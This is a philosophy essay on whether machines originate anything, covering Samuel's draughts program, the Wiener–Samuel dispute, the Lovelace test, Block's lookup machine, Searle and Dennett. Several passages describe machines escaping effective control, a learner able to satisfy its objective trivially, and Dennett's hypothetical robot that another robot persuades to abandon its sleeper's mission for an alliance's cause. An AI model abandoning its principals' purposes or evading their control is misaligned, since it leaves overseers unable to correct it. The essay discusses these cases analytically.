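In Samuel's draughts program, unlike Lomont's, even the standard for judging a position changed as the program played. How it changed matters for the dispute that followed.

The program ran on an IBM 704 and took about 30 seconds per move. According to Samuel, it usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went further when a capture was possible, up to a limit of 20. It then scored the positions it had reached and worked backwards from them, as Lomont's program did.

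The score was a sum of terms:

score = piece advantage + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature compares the two sides in some respect, such as how many squares they can move to or how well they control the centre. Samuel fixed the piece advantage himself, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the simpler one, which he called rote learning, the program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had worked out for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score was already based on looking three moves further, it got the benefit of looking six moves ahead with little more computation than three moves required. The program eventually had about 53,000 saved positions. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game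 hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice".

Rote learning also needed help that Samuel hadn't expected to give. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so once the program had saved them all, every move looked equally good and nothing in the scores directed it toward finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for each move that separated it from the present position, so that the program chose a quick win over a slow one and a slow defeat over a quick one.

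In the more ambitious method, the program adjusted the weights. Samuel had two versions of it play each other. One, Alpha, changed its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel assumed that three losses meant Alpha's weights were changing in the wrong direction, so the program then cut Alpha's largest weight to zero.

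Alpha adjusted the weights by comparing an earlier score with a later one. Suppose it scored a position at +4 and, after its own move and the opponent's reply, looked ahead again and got +10. It had presumably undervalued the earlier position, so the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections. It gave much larger weights to features with better records, so that a feature whose record was three times as good as another's got eight times the weight. When a feature repeatedly had the worst record, Alpha replaced it with one from a reserve list. There were 38 features besides the piece advantage, with 16 in use at any time.

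Samuel found his program Alpha's play "extremely poor" in the first seven games of a series of 28. By the last seven, people were calling it a better-than-average player. During the series, at least 20 features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with the opposite sign, so the program now counted as bad what it had counted as good, or the reverse. After Samuel made the learning more cautious, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, drew six and lost four.

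The program could beat its author after 8 or 10 hours of play, but that was not a high standard. In his 1967 report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel calls the programmer "not a very good checker player." He also says that in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games by mail against the program, though Hellman drew a hurried game in person.

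The program's improvement within the series is better evidence that it had learned something Samuel didn't know than the fact that it outplayed him. Samuel's instructions stayed the same from the first game to the twenty-eighth, while the weights changed and the play got better. A machine that applied his own ideas about draughts faster and more accurately than he could might also have beaten him, as a calculator beats its designer at arithmetic, so outplaying him doesn't by itself prove that the program had learned anything new.

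### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) says that people should entirely reject the idea that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. His main example is draughts programs that learn. He says they take 10 to 20 hours to surpass their programmer, rather longer than Samuel's own figure, and concludes that they escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

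Wiener rejects this argument for two reasons. He thinks that game-playing programs show originality, both in their tactics and in the weights they come to give to different features. He also points out that machines work much faster than people, so even if a person can eventually understand anything a machine does, the understanding may come too late to be of use. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he realises that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

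The factory in this example does exactly what it is told, which is to make as many bottles as possible. So Wiener's warning applies even to machines that follow their instructions and don't learn. It requires only that people can cause things they haven't thought of. The argument in premises also goes wrong because people can do this.

Samuel replied in September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He grants that a program might one day revise its own rules, but says that somebody would first have to tell it how. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he says, must believe either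 in magic or that human will is an illusion.

It is odd that Samuel, who wrote this particular program, says that nothing comes out which has not been put in. But the program gives him some support, most strongly in its treatment of the piece advantage. Samuel decided that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and the program could never change this. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and Samuel notes that learning would only have made it better at doing so. He calls the sign "in effect, one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

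Alpha learns by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones. Samuel explains that without the fixed piece advantage, Alpha could achieve perfect agreement by scoring every position by the number of squares on the board, which never changes and has nothing to do with playing well. So the program's aim came from Samuel, and without that aim its learning would not necessarily have improved its play.

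His case is weaker for what the program learned in pursuit of the aim. After 42 games in the second series, the largest weight belonged to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel intended the program to give a large weight to whatever went with good results, and this feature turned out to do so. If the program's preference is called a "subsidiary intention" derived from his, "derived" is no more precise than "put in". The preference followed from both what Samuel wrote and the games the program happened to play, and he didn't know beforehand what it would be.

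Samuel's reasons for studying learning count against him here too. He opens his 1959 paper by complaining that programmers have to specify their methods in minute and exact detail, which is slow and expensive, and he hopes that learning will eventually remove the need for much of this work. Learning can save programmers this work only if the machine ends up with something they haven't worked out themselves.

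Wiener overstates the program's originality. He admits that the list of features it can consider may be rigid, but doesn't say how much this matters. The program couldn't invent a feature, and in 1967 Samuel reported no progress in finding a way to let it. Some of the best players in the world had advised him on the list, but they couldn't put most of what they knew into words he could use. If a draughts master relied on some aspect of the position that no one had described, the program couldn't discover it.

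The two men disagree less about purposes than the tone of the exchange suggests. Wiener says that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", so he, too, thinks the purpose comes from people. He worries that the machine may pursue it by means nobody foresaw, until it is too late to interfere. Samuel's reply that the machine has no will of its own doesn't answer this worry, because the bottle factory has no will either.

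Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) says that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a letter about one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still accuses those who share Wiener's later views of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He may be right about who deserves the blame when something goes wrong. But people can deserve blame for results they never thought of, so his remark doesn't support the claim that everything a machine does was in its programmer's mind.

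### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that Turing's remarks about surprise did not do justice to Lovelace. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they propose a stricter test of whether a machine originates anything. The machine must produce some output, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, which excludes a lucky hardware fault. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must also be unable to use the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions to explain how it produced the output.

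The test handles Turing's voltages well. His surprise wouldn't count, because he could have explained it after a moment's thought. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own story-writing program, BRUTUS, also fails, because they know how they arranged for it to write its stories. Samuel's program fails too. Samuel couldn't have predicted its weights, but he devised the rule for adjusting them and could look them up afterwards, since the program regularly printed its 12 leading features with a count of how often it had adjusted each.

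But it isn't clear what should count as an explanation. If tracing every step of the computation is enough, then a designer with enough time can explain anything a working computer does. The test would then rule out originality in advance, and no computer could pass it, however good its stories were.

If an explanation has to be something a person can understand, a machine can pass the test by being obscure. A badly written program that produces dreadful stories would pass if its author no longer understood how it worked. If she then tidied the code and saw what it was doing, the program would fail, though its stories would be the same as before. Neural networks whose algorithm nobody wrote could pass for the same poor reason, that nobody understands how they work.

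The test depends on facts about the designer, although the question was about the machine. It gives a strange result when applied to a person. If scientists could explain in detail how a composer's brain produced a tune, they would have learned a lot about composing, but few people would conclude that someone else had written the tune.

### Design decisions and unforeseen outputs

A similar argument continues about generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, takes a position close to Samuel's. He says that, at least until someone builds a machine with general intelligence, AI systems get their intentions from outside and their outcomes are "primarily the result of design decisions, including random factors or errors". A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, but only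 because its developers chose to build in some randomness. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers adjust it as they would any other tool.

Rehak's reason is largely political. He thinks that people who talk about what an AI "decided" divert attention from the companies and authorities that built or bought it, and this is a fair warning. But he uses the word "decisions" very loosely when he explains where particular outputs come from. A developer who adds randomness decides that answers will vary, but doesn't decide what any of them will be, and nobody decides on an error. If design decisions include both, the phrase covers nearly everything a designed system could do, and Rehak has told us only that people caused it.

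*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, rejects the suggestion that the intentions behind an AI system's creative work are really those of its programmers, the people who chose its training data and the users who wrote the prompts. Its reason is that none of these people "can accurately envision what the AI system is going to produce". Users often contribute only a short prompt, and some image generators have a language model rewrite that prompt before generating the image. Programmers regularly see results they did not foresee. The paper allows that the situation may be different when one person builds or curates a small model and also prompts it.

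Requiring people to foresee a result accurately before they can take credit for it seems too strict. A film director doesn't know exactly how an actor will deliver a line, and a photographer may take two hundred pictures of a wedding to find ten good ones. Both can reasonably claim some of the credit because they knew what sort of thing they wanted and recognised it when they got it. A user who asks for forty pictures of a lighthouse and keeps one is at least a little like the photographer. But Pearson and colleagues are right that neither the user nor the company behind the system had the picture in mind beforehand.

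They also say that denying AI systems creativity clashes with the way people now talk. The phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more common in the news. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because an author who writes that there is no such thing as creative AI also adds to the count. Even if everybody used the phrase sincerely, that wouldn't show where the ideas in a particular picture came from.

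The fact that no person foresaw a picture doesn't show that the machine that made it is creative, since a gambler can't foresee the roll of a die either. Pearson and colleagues therefore argue that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not purely at random, whether or not anyone consciously intends them. In an example they take from the philosopher Berys Gaut, somebody walking through a studio knocks over some pots of paint, and the paint happens to land on a canvas and make a beautiful picture. On their account, the person wasn't creative because knocking over more paint would almost certainly just make a mess. A system that produces striking pictures in response to thousands of different requests can't have made them all by that kind of accident.

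## Stored answers and answers worked out

A system can reliably give good answers to thousands of different requests because somebody else worked out every answer beforehand. Munroe's map does this for noughts and crosses. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that does it for conversation.

Block was attacking the idea, which some people had drawn from Turing's test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He wanted to describe a machine that had this capacity but no intelligence.

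### Block's machine

The test lasts an hour, and the judge and the machine take turns typing a sentence. Since a keyboard has a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed, only a finite number of conversations can take place in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists them all and keeps those in which the second speaker always makes sense. The judge, who types first, is free to type nonsense.

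When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It may switch to a different conversation at every turn, but its replies still fit together because it picks only from conversations that match everything typed so far.

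In another version, the team writes just one reply to each thing the judge could type first, then one to each thing the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The team might imagine how one particular person would answer. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, suggests his Aunt Bubbles. When asked to explain general relativity, she tells the judge to ask her nephew, the professor.

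Block says that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." He accepts that it can hold a conversation, and his argument depends on this, because a machine that couldn't would not be a counterexample to the definition.

### The size of the list

Suppose the judge uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words and types 50 remarks of 20 words each. If any word can go in any place, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible remarks, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are then (10⁸⁰)⁵⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 remarks, and the team needs a reply ready for each. Block suggests limiting the test to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, but that still leaves about 10²⁹³⁰ sequences.

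Block's own estimate is lower because he leaves out nonsense. He starts from a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But the machine has to answer nonsense too. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters per remark, including some invented words and punctuation, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. Over 50 exchanges that comes to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, although McDermott gives the total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

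In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber reverses the calculation and asks how long such a machine could keep talking. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, as if the speaker chose it from 32 equally likely words. He generously allows one bit of storage for every cube of space whose sides are a Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. A machine that filled the universe could then talk for about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, the machine would gain 0.6 seconds. The machine also couldn't fetch answers from storage faster than light, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds.

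Block accepts that his machine is physically impossible but says this doesn't matter, because a definition has to hold whatever the laws of physics are. If intelligence were by definition the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be as contradictory as a married bachelor. So he only has to describe such a machine without contradicting himself, and he seems to have done that.

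The impossibility of building Block's machine matters when judging a real one. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a judge can be sure that no real machine contains a list bigger than the universe. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up must therefore be working out at least some of its replies. Shieber concludes that nobody can dismiss such a machine on the grounds that it might be Block's, though he doesn't claim that this proves it intelligent.

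Block thinks that a smaller list plus a few tricks might be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. McDermott doubts it. In one of his examples, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. Block's list needs separate conversations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program can save that space by storing the name and inserting it later, but then it has worked out a very small part of its answer, since nobody wrote the reply with "Pradeep" in it. McDermott argues that nobody knows how to shrink the list to a manageable size without solving the hard problems of how people use language, and a program that solved those would no longer be obviously stupid.

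### Echoes

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies as long as a sensible person is at the other end. Nobody credits the radio with the replies. His machine also passes on what other people thought of, but the person on the radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finish their work before the judge types a word and could all be dead by the time of the test. If the person on the radio leaves, the radio can't answer anything, so Block says that his machine has a capacity to reply and the radio has none.

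He also describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays the same move against the second, and then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first. He repeats this throughout the games. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones will finish with either a win and a loss or two draws, a remarkable result for someone who has only copied moves. Jones read about the method in a comic book, so using it doesn't show that he is clever either.

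Block calls such performances echoes. A performance echoes a person's intelligence to the extent that this person came up with what is clever in it and the performer only copied it or looked it up. Jones's chess is not evidence that he is intelligent, though he may be a brilliant lawyer.

Block adds in a note that his machine is unintelligent because looking up a line in a list is such an elementary process, not because its replies echo its programmers. If the same machine and its list came into being by a cosmic accident, it would have no programmers to echo, but it would be just as stupid. So Block's claim that the machine has no intelligence doesn't depend on his claim that the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

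Block says that whether a machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers depends on what they put into it. If his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and placed it at that point in that conversation, and his colleagues can congratulate him on it. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and these made it intelligent, Block says its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked with enormous skill to produce it.

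Block's reply suggests asking whether anybody thought of the particular answer a machine gives to a particular question. Anyone who did has a claim to whatever is clever in it. But even if nobody did, the machine may be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. Block says intelligence also requires a certain "richness" in how a system processes information, perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he can't say much more about what this richness is.

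### Ben-Yami's objection

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than what goes on inside it. He compares it to a man who recites love poetry to a woman while someone else whispers the lines to him. He concludes that Block has not shown that inner processes matter to psychology, and that the example even supports a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves. Following Wittgenstein, he says there may be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

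The comparison is good. The suitor is reciting, which is different from talking to someone, even if the words are the same. Someone who spots his friend in the bushes can tell this without examining the suitor's brain.

But it isn't clear what Ben-Yami can count as behaviour. If he means the words on the judge's screen, he can't fault them, because the machine would have typed something sensible whatever the judge had said. If behaviour also includes who composed the words and when, he can say that the machine only recites. But then two machines could do the same thing in every possible test and still count as behaving differently. Most people who favour behaviourism do so because it avoids hidden differences of this sort.

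Block's accidental machine is an even harder case for Ben-Yami, since nobody supplied its replies. He could perhaps say that it isn't using language, any more than the wind is when it happens to scratch a word in the sand. That may be true, but a person who typed the same words would be using language. The obvious explanation for the difference is that her replies depend on what she understands, which is a fact about what goes on inside her.

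Ben-Yami has a stronger case when he says that we don't wait for news about people's brains before we call them intelligent. Block isn't sure what he would say if it turned out that everybody worked by looking up lines in a list, but he might then have to call his machine intelligent too. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he himself turned out to be God. An atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist, and Block thinks there is overwhelming evidence that people don't work by searching lists.

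### Opening books and endgame tables

Deep Blue's knight sacrifice against Kasparov came from its opening book, so the machine was repeating a stored move. Human grandmasters memorise openings too. When a grandmaster plays a dozen moves from memory, they may show how clever somebody else was, and his opponent has to judge his ability from the rest of the game.

Other moves came partly from grandmasters and partly from Deep Blue's own search. When Deep Blue searched and then chose a move that was popular with grandmasters, they deserved some of the credit for suggesting it.

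An endgame table also stores its answers, but no person worked them out. It covers every position with a particular small set of pieces, such as king and rook against king. Three pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways, or 524,288 if one counts whose turn it is. This includes impossible positions, such as those with two pieces on one square. To fill in the table, a program first finds every position in which the lone king is in checkmate. It then finds every position from which the side with the rook can reach one of these, and marks it as a win in one move. Next it marks every position in which all the lone king's moves lead to positions already marked as wins. It repeats the last two steps until nothing is left to mark. Any legal position that remains is a draw.

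Another program can then play these endings perfectly by looking up the result of each possible move. This lookup is as simple as the one in Block's machine. But if the program plays a brilliant winning move, none of its programmers can claim to have thought of it. They deserve credit for knowing the rules of chess and for the idea of working backwards from checkmate, but they might be weak players who would have missed the win.

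Block contrasts behaviour that reflects a machine's own intelligence with behaviour that reflects only its programmers' intelligence. Moves looked up in an endgame table don't seem to fit either description. One could say they echo the program that filled in the table, which only applied the rules of chess to one position after another. If that doesn't count as intelligence, a move can look brilliant without reflecting anyone's intelligence. So showing that a machine looked up a clever answer doesn't show that the answer came from its programmers.

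McDermott argues against Block by describing a conversation table that nobody wrote. Suppose a computer model of an aunt worked out its replies much as she does and were as intelligent as she is. Programmers have tools that automatically rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does, for example by replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. McDermott argues that, because the conversation lasts only an hour, enough of these rewritings would turn the model into Block's table. He can't find any plausible point in the series at which the intelligence would disappear, so he concludes that if the model has a mind, the table has one too.

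This doesn't follow. There is no precise moment at which a child becomes an adult, but adults aren't children. And something important does change as the tool rewrites the model. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, but to replace part of the model with a stored reply, the tool has to work out what the model would have said by carrying out the model's own steps. By the end, it has done this for every possible conversation, so the table has nothing left to work out. If the model was intelligent, the table is repeating what the model's intelligence produced.

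### The student who memorises proofs

A stored answer can still belong to the system that gives it. If a student solves a problem at home and writes out her solution from memory in the exam, it is still her solution. The same may be true of a program that works out an endgame table and then plays from it.

A student who has memorised somebody else's proof is harder to judge, because he may or may not understand it. Take the proof that √2 is not a fraction. Suppose it were a fraction a/b in its lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. But if a is even, a² is divisible by 4, so b² is even and b is even too. Then a/b wasn't in its lowest terms, which contradicts the assumption.

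A student could learn these sentences by heart without following them. Block makes a similar point about someone who speaks only English and memorises replies in Chinese. To find out whether the student understands the proof, the examiner can ask him about √3. He should be able to replace "even" with "divisible by 3" and adjust the rest. Then she can ask about √4. If he understands the proof, he will see that it fails here, because a² can be divisible by 4 when a is not, as when a is 2. Otherwise, he may replace every 2 with 4 and wrongly conclude that √4, which is 2, cannot be written as a fraction.

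He could have memorised the answers to these questions as well. The examiner can best guard against this by choosing questions at random from a large stock. If he has memorised 50 proofs out of 1,000 and she picks five, the chance that he knows all five is about one in 3.9 million. Shieber makes the same point about conversation, where the stock of possible questions is so large that nobody could memorise a useful fraction of the answers. Good replies to a random sample of questions are therefore strong evidence that a system could answer many others.

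The proof that √2 is irrational is more than two thousand years old, so everyone who gives it today is repeating someone else's idea. A student who can adapt it to √3 and see why it fails for √4 understands it, even though he didn't discover it. If he applied the same steps to √4 and concluded that 2 is irrational, that would show he didn't understand the proof.

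## Purposes given by others and purposes of one's own

A student who copies out the proof about √2 without understanding it still writes sentences about √2, because mathematicians use the symbol for that number. This would be true even if he thought the symbol meant something else. Perhaps everything a machine prints is similar, and its moves count as chess moves and its answers as answers only because people treat them that way. That would be a reason to deny that a machine's intelligence is its own, even when nobody else had worked out its answers.

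### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg isn't about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it covers much more than intending to do something. An intention is one example, because it is about what the person means to do.

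Being about something differs from ordinary relations, such as sitting on a chair, in two ways. First, the object doesn't have to exist. Someone can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Second, it matters how the object is described. A man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. Purposes share both features. For example, a hunter can lie in wait for an antelope that no longer exists because it died yesterday.

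The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use it to talk about him. It has derived intentionality, which is meaning that a thing has only because others gave it. Pictures and signposts, two examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also seem to get their meaning from minds. If minds don't get theirs from anything else, they have original intentionality, which is meaning or purpose that a thing has in its own right.

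John Haugeland gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people made it to be read. Suppose somebody puts the text into a computer and turns the index into a program that answers typed questions. A naive user might think he was talking to someone, but the computer is still a reference book, only easier to use. Now suppose the computer plays chess instead, and so has the goal of beating its opponent. Some of its internal states represent the current position, and others represent possible continuations. It still seems natural to say that it has this goal and these representations only because people wanted a chess machine.

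Dennett and Haugeland say this is persuasive but isn't really an argument. It relies on readers extending their intuition about an obvious case, the encyclopedia, to everything anyone could build.

### Searle's room

Searle (1980) does give an argument, in *Minds, brains, and programs*. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer "no", and so could a program with general information about restaurants.

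Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and his replies answers. With good enough rules, his replies would be as good as a native speaker's. But he wouldn't understand a word of the story, and he concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

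Searle thinks people say that an adding machine knows how to add, or that an automatic door knows when to open, because tools are extensions of human purposes. He regards these expressions as harmless metaphors. In the literal sense, he says, a computer understands as much as a car does, which is "exactly nothing".

An obvious objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole, including the rules and the scraps of paper, might understand Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, no part of him would. That doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do something that the person can't. A man's immune system, for example, can distinguish between viruses that he can't tell apart. The objection therefore survives, but it gives no reason to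 think that the system does understand anything.

Searle's argument is about understanding, so he can accept that the man and the rules together have a competence that the man lacks, just as MENACE's boxes and operator together have one that the operator lacks. His argument also doesn't imply that the programmers have the missing understanding, since they presumably know Chinese but may never have read the story about the hamburger.

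Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion in *Machines and the mental* (1985) by asking what difference the meaning of a machine's symbols makes to the machine. He argues that if the symbols mean something only because people have agreed that they do, their meaning is irrelevant to what the machine is doing. Suppose a chess program stores a rook as the number 5. If everyone forgot about chess and read the stored board as a seating plan, with each 5 standing for a guest, the program would still go through the same steps.

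The numbers in a chess program could be read as a seating plan, but that wouldn't explain why the program avoids some arrangements and not others, whereas reading them as chess pieces makes sense of the whole computation. People chose the numbers, but once the program is running, they can't make its states represent just anything they like.

### The coin detector

Daniel Dennett, who disagrees with both Searle and Dretske, starts from a machine that everyone agrees about. In his article with Haugeland, a soft-drink machine contains a device that its makers designed to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, which one might translate as "this is a quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts the device into state Q, and then the device has made a mistake.

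Suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. Ordinary vending machines can't distinguish a US quarter from a Panamanian quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. The device therefore works well in Panama, but there it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a dud. If people feed it 990 quarters and 10 quarter-balboas and it accepts them all, it has made 10 mistakes if it is in Ohio and 990 if it is in Panama, even though the device is the same inside.

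A vending machine's coin mechanism doesn't determine which acceptances are mistakes, because it responds only to properties such as weight, thickness and material. One could call it a detector of "quarters, quarter-balboas or suitable metal discs", and then it would never make a mistake. That description is wrong only because nobody wants a machine that dispenses drinks in exchange for metal discs.

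According to Dennett, the meaning of the device's response to its first quarter-balboa in Panama depends on how the device got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to recognise these coins, the response is correct. If it arrived by accident, the response means nothing, at least until somebody notices that the device is useful and adopts it.

Both sides can accept this about a coin detector. People tend to call two different things the machine's ability: its capacity to sort discs by their physical properties, which it keeps wherever it goes, and its success in sorting them, which depends on a task that people set.

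Dennett's opponents begin to disagree with him when he says the same about people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then takes him, without his knowledge, to a planet where the animals in the fields look just like horses but belong to another species. When he looks out of the window and sees one of them, does he mistakenly think "horse", or does he have a correct thought about the local animal? Dretske, Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor think there must be a fact about what Jones means, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the coin detector on its first day in Panama.

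He may be right about Jones's first day. If Jones has never had any reason to distinguish the two species, perhaps nothing in his mind or his past determines which one he is thinking about. But this shows only that his thought is unsettled between two very similar animals. The franchise could give the coin detector an entirely different purpose, such as holding a door open, and then nothing it did with coins would be a mistake. A new owner or new surroundings could not change the purpose of Jones's thought about a horse so completely.

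Another difference is who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A frog, a much simpler animal than Jones, will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. A frog that eats only pellets starves, whatever anyone wants from it, so there is reason to call the snap a mistake, even though one could describe the frog as a detector of small dark moving things. When a vending machine accepts a metal disc, the owner, not the machine, loses the price of a drink.

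### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett's next example is a machine on which a person's life depends. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than four hundred years, and you can't rely on descendants you will never meet. You could build a fixed installation in a carefully chosen place, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule and can move away from danger and look for energy.

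You will be asleep and unable to tell the robot what to do, so it needs to recognise threats, make its own plans and learn from its mistakes. If other people have had the same idea, it will meet other robots competing for the same fuel and water, and it will need to work out when to cooperate with them. To do all this, it will probably need to monitor its own states and be able to report on them. Dennett thinks it would do quite well in a typed conversation of the kind Turing proposed.

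Unlike Gell's traps and landmines, this robot can change its behavior to achieve its ends. If a river dries up, it looks for another, and if an ally cheats, it may leave the alliance. It therefore seems to have agency in the sense of acting for ends, unless agency also requires that the ends be its own.

The robot may also act against its maker's purposes. Its plans can lead it into projects that last a century, and some of these may be bad for the sleeper despite all his precautions. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and serve some other cause.

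Suppose that in 2150 the robot joins several others in defending a reservoir. In 2180 the capsule fails and the sleeper dies, but the robot now puts the alliance above everything else and keeps defending the reservoir. It is hard to call this the sleeper's purpose, since the sleeper never thought of the reservoir, would have objected to the alliance, and is now dead. Samuel would have called the robot's purpose a "subsidiary intention" derived from its programmer's, but it no longer serves the intention it came from. We can say either that the robot has this purpose, or that nobody has it and the robot only behaves as if it did.

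Dennett's opponents have to choose the second answer if they hold that no artefact can have more than derived intentionality. The robot would then only seem to plan, decide and see, even if it carried on long after everyone who gave it a purpose had died.

### Are human purposes derived too?

Dennett replies that human beings are in the same position as the robot. He borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins the picture of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't see or plan, so over many generations natural selection has produced bodies and brains that do it for them. People have other interests as well, and a couple who use contraception act against their genes' "interests" much as the robot acts against the sleeper's. The argument then runs as follows:

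Premise 1: If a thing owes its purposes to whatever designed it, those purposes are merely derived.

Premise 2: Natural selection designed human beings, and they owe their purposes to it.

Conclusion: Human purposes are merely derived.

Dennett accepts the conclusion. He and Haugeland compare a shopping list on paper with one that a shopper has memorised. The marks on the paper clearly have only derived intentionality, and Dennett and Haugeland hold that whatever stores the list in the brain has exactly the same status. People who can't accept the conclusion have to reject one of the premises. But they used Premise 1 to show that the robot's purposes weren't its own, so if they reject it, they need another reason to treat the robot differently.

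### Does natural selection intend anything?

One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject Premise 2. A sleeper who builds a robot knows what he wants from it, but natural selection doesn't know or want anything. Human beings therefore have nothing to derive their purposes from, so their purposes must be original. Fodor made a related complaint. According to an unfriendly summary in Evolving Thoughts' *the disconnect between biology*, he argued that "selection" is only a metaphor because nobody does the selecting.

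Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a pleasant rhythm, so their purpose is to pump blood. He adds that not every meaning can come from someone who already meant something, because then there would be no first meaning. He thinks natural selection has the advantage that it can produce creatures with purposes without having any purposes itself.

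This explains how hearts can have a function, but it doesn't show that thoughts get their meaning from something else, as sentences do. The sentence about Elba is about Napoleon because the people who use it have him in mind. Natural selection may have produced the kind of brain that can think about Napoleon, but the thought can't have got its subject from natural selection, because that process isn't about anything.

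*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) objects more generally that Dennett seems to want four different conclusions and that his discussion establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of the four are that human beings have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between derived and original intentionality. These two are hard to hold together, because if there is no distinction, saying that all human intentionality is derived tells us little.

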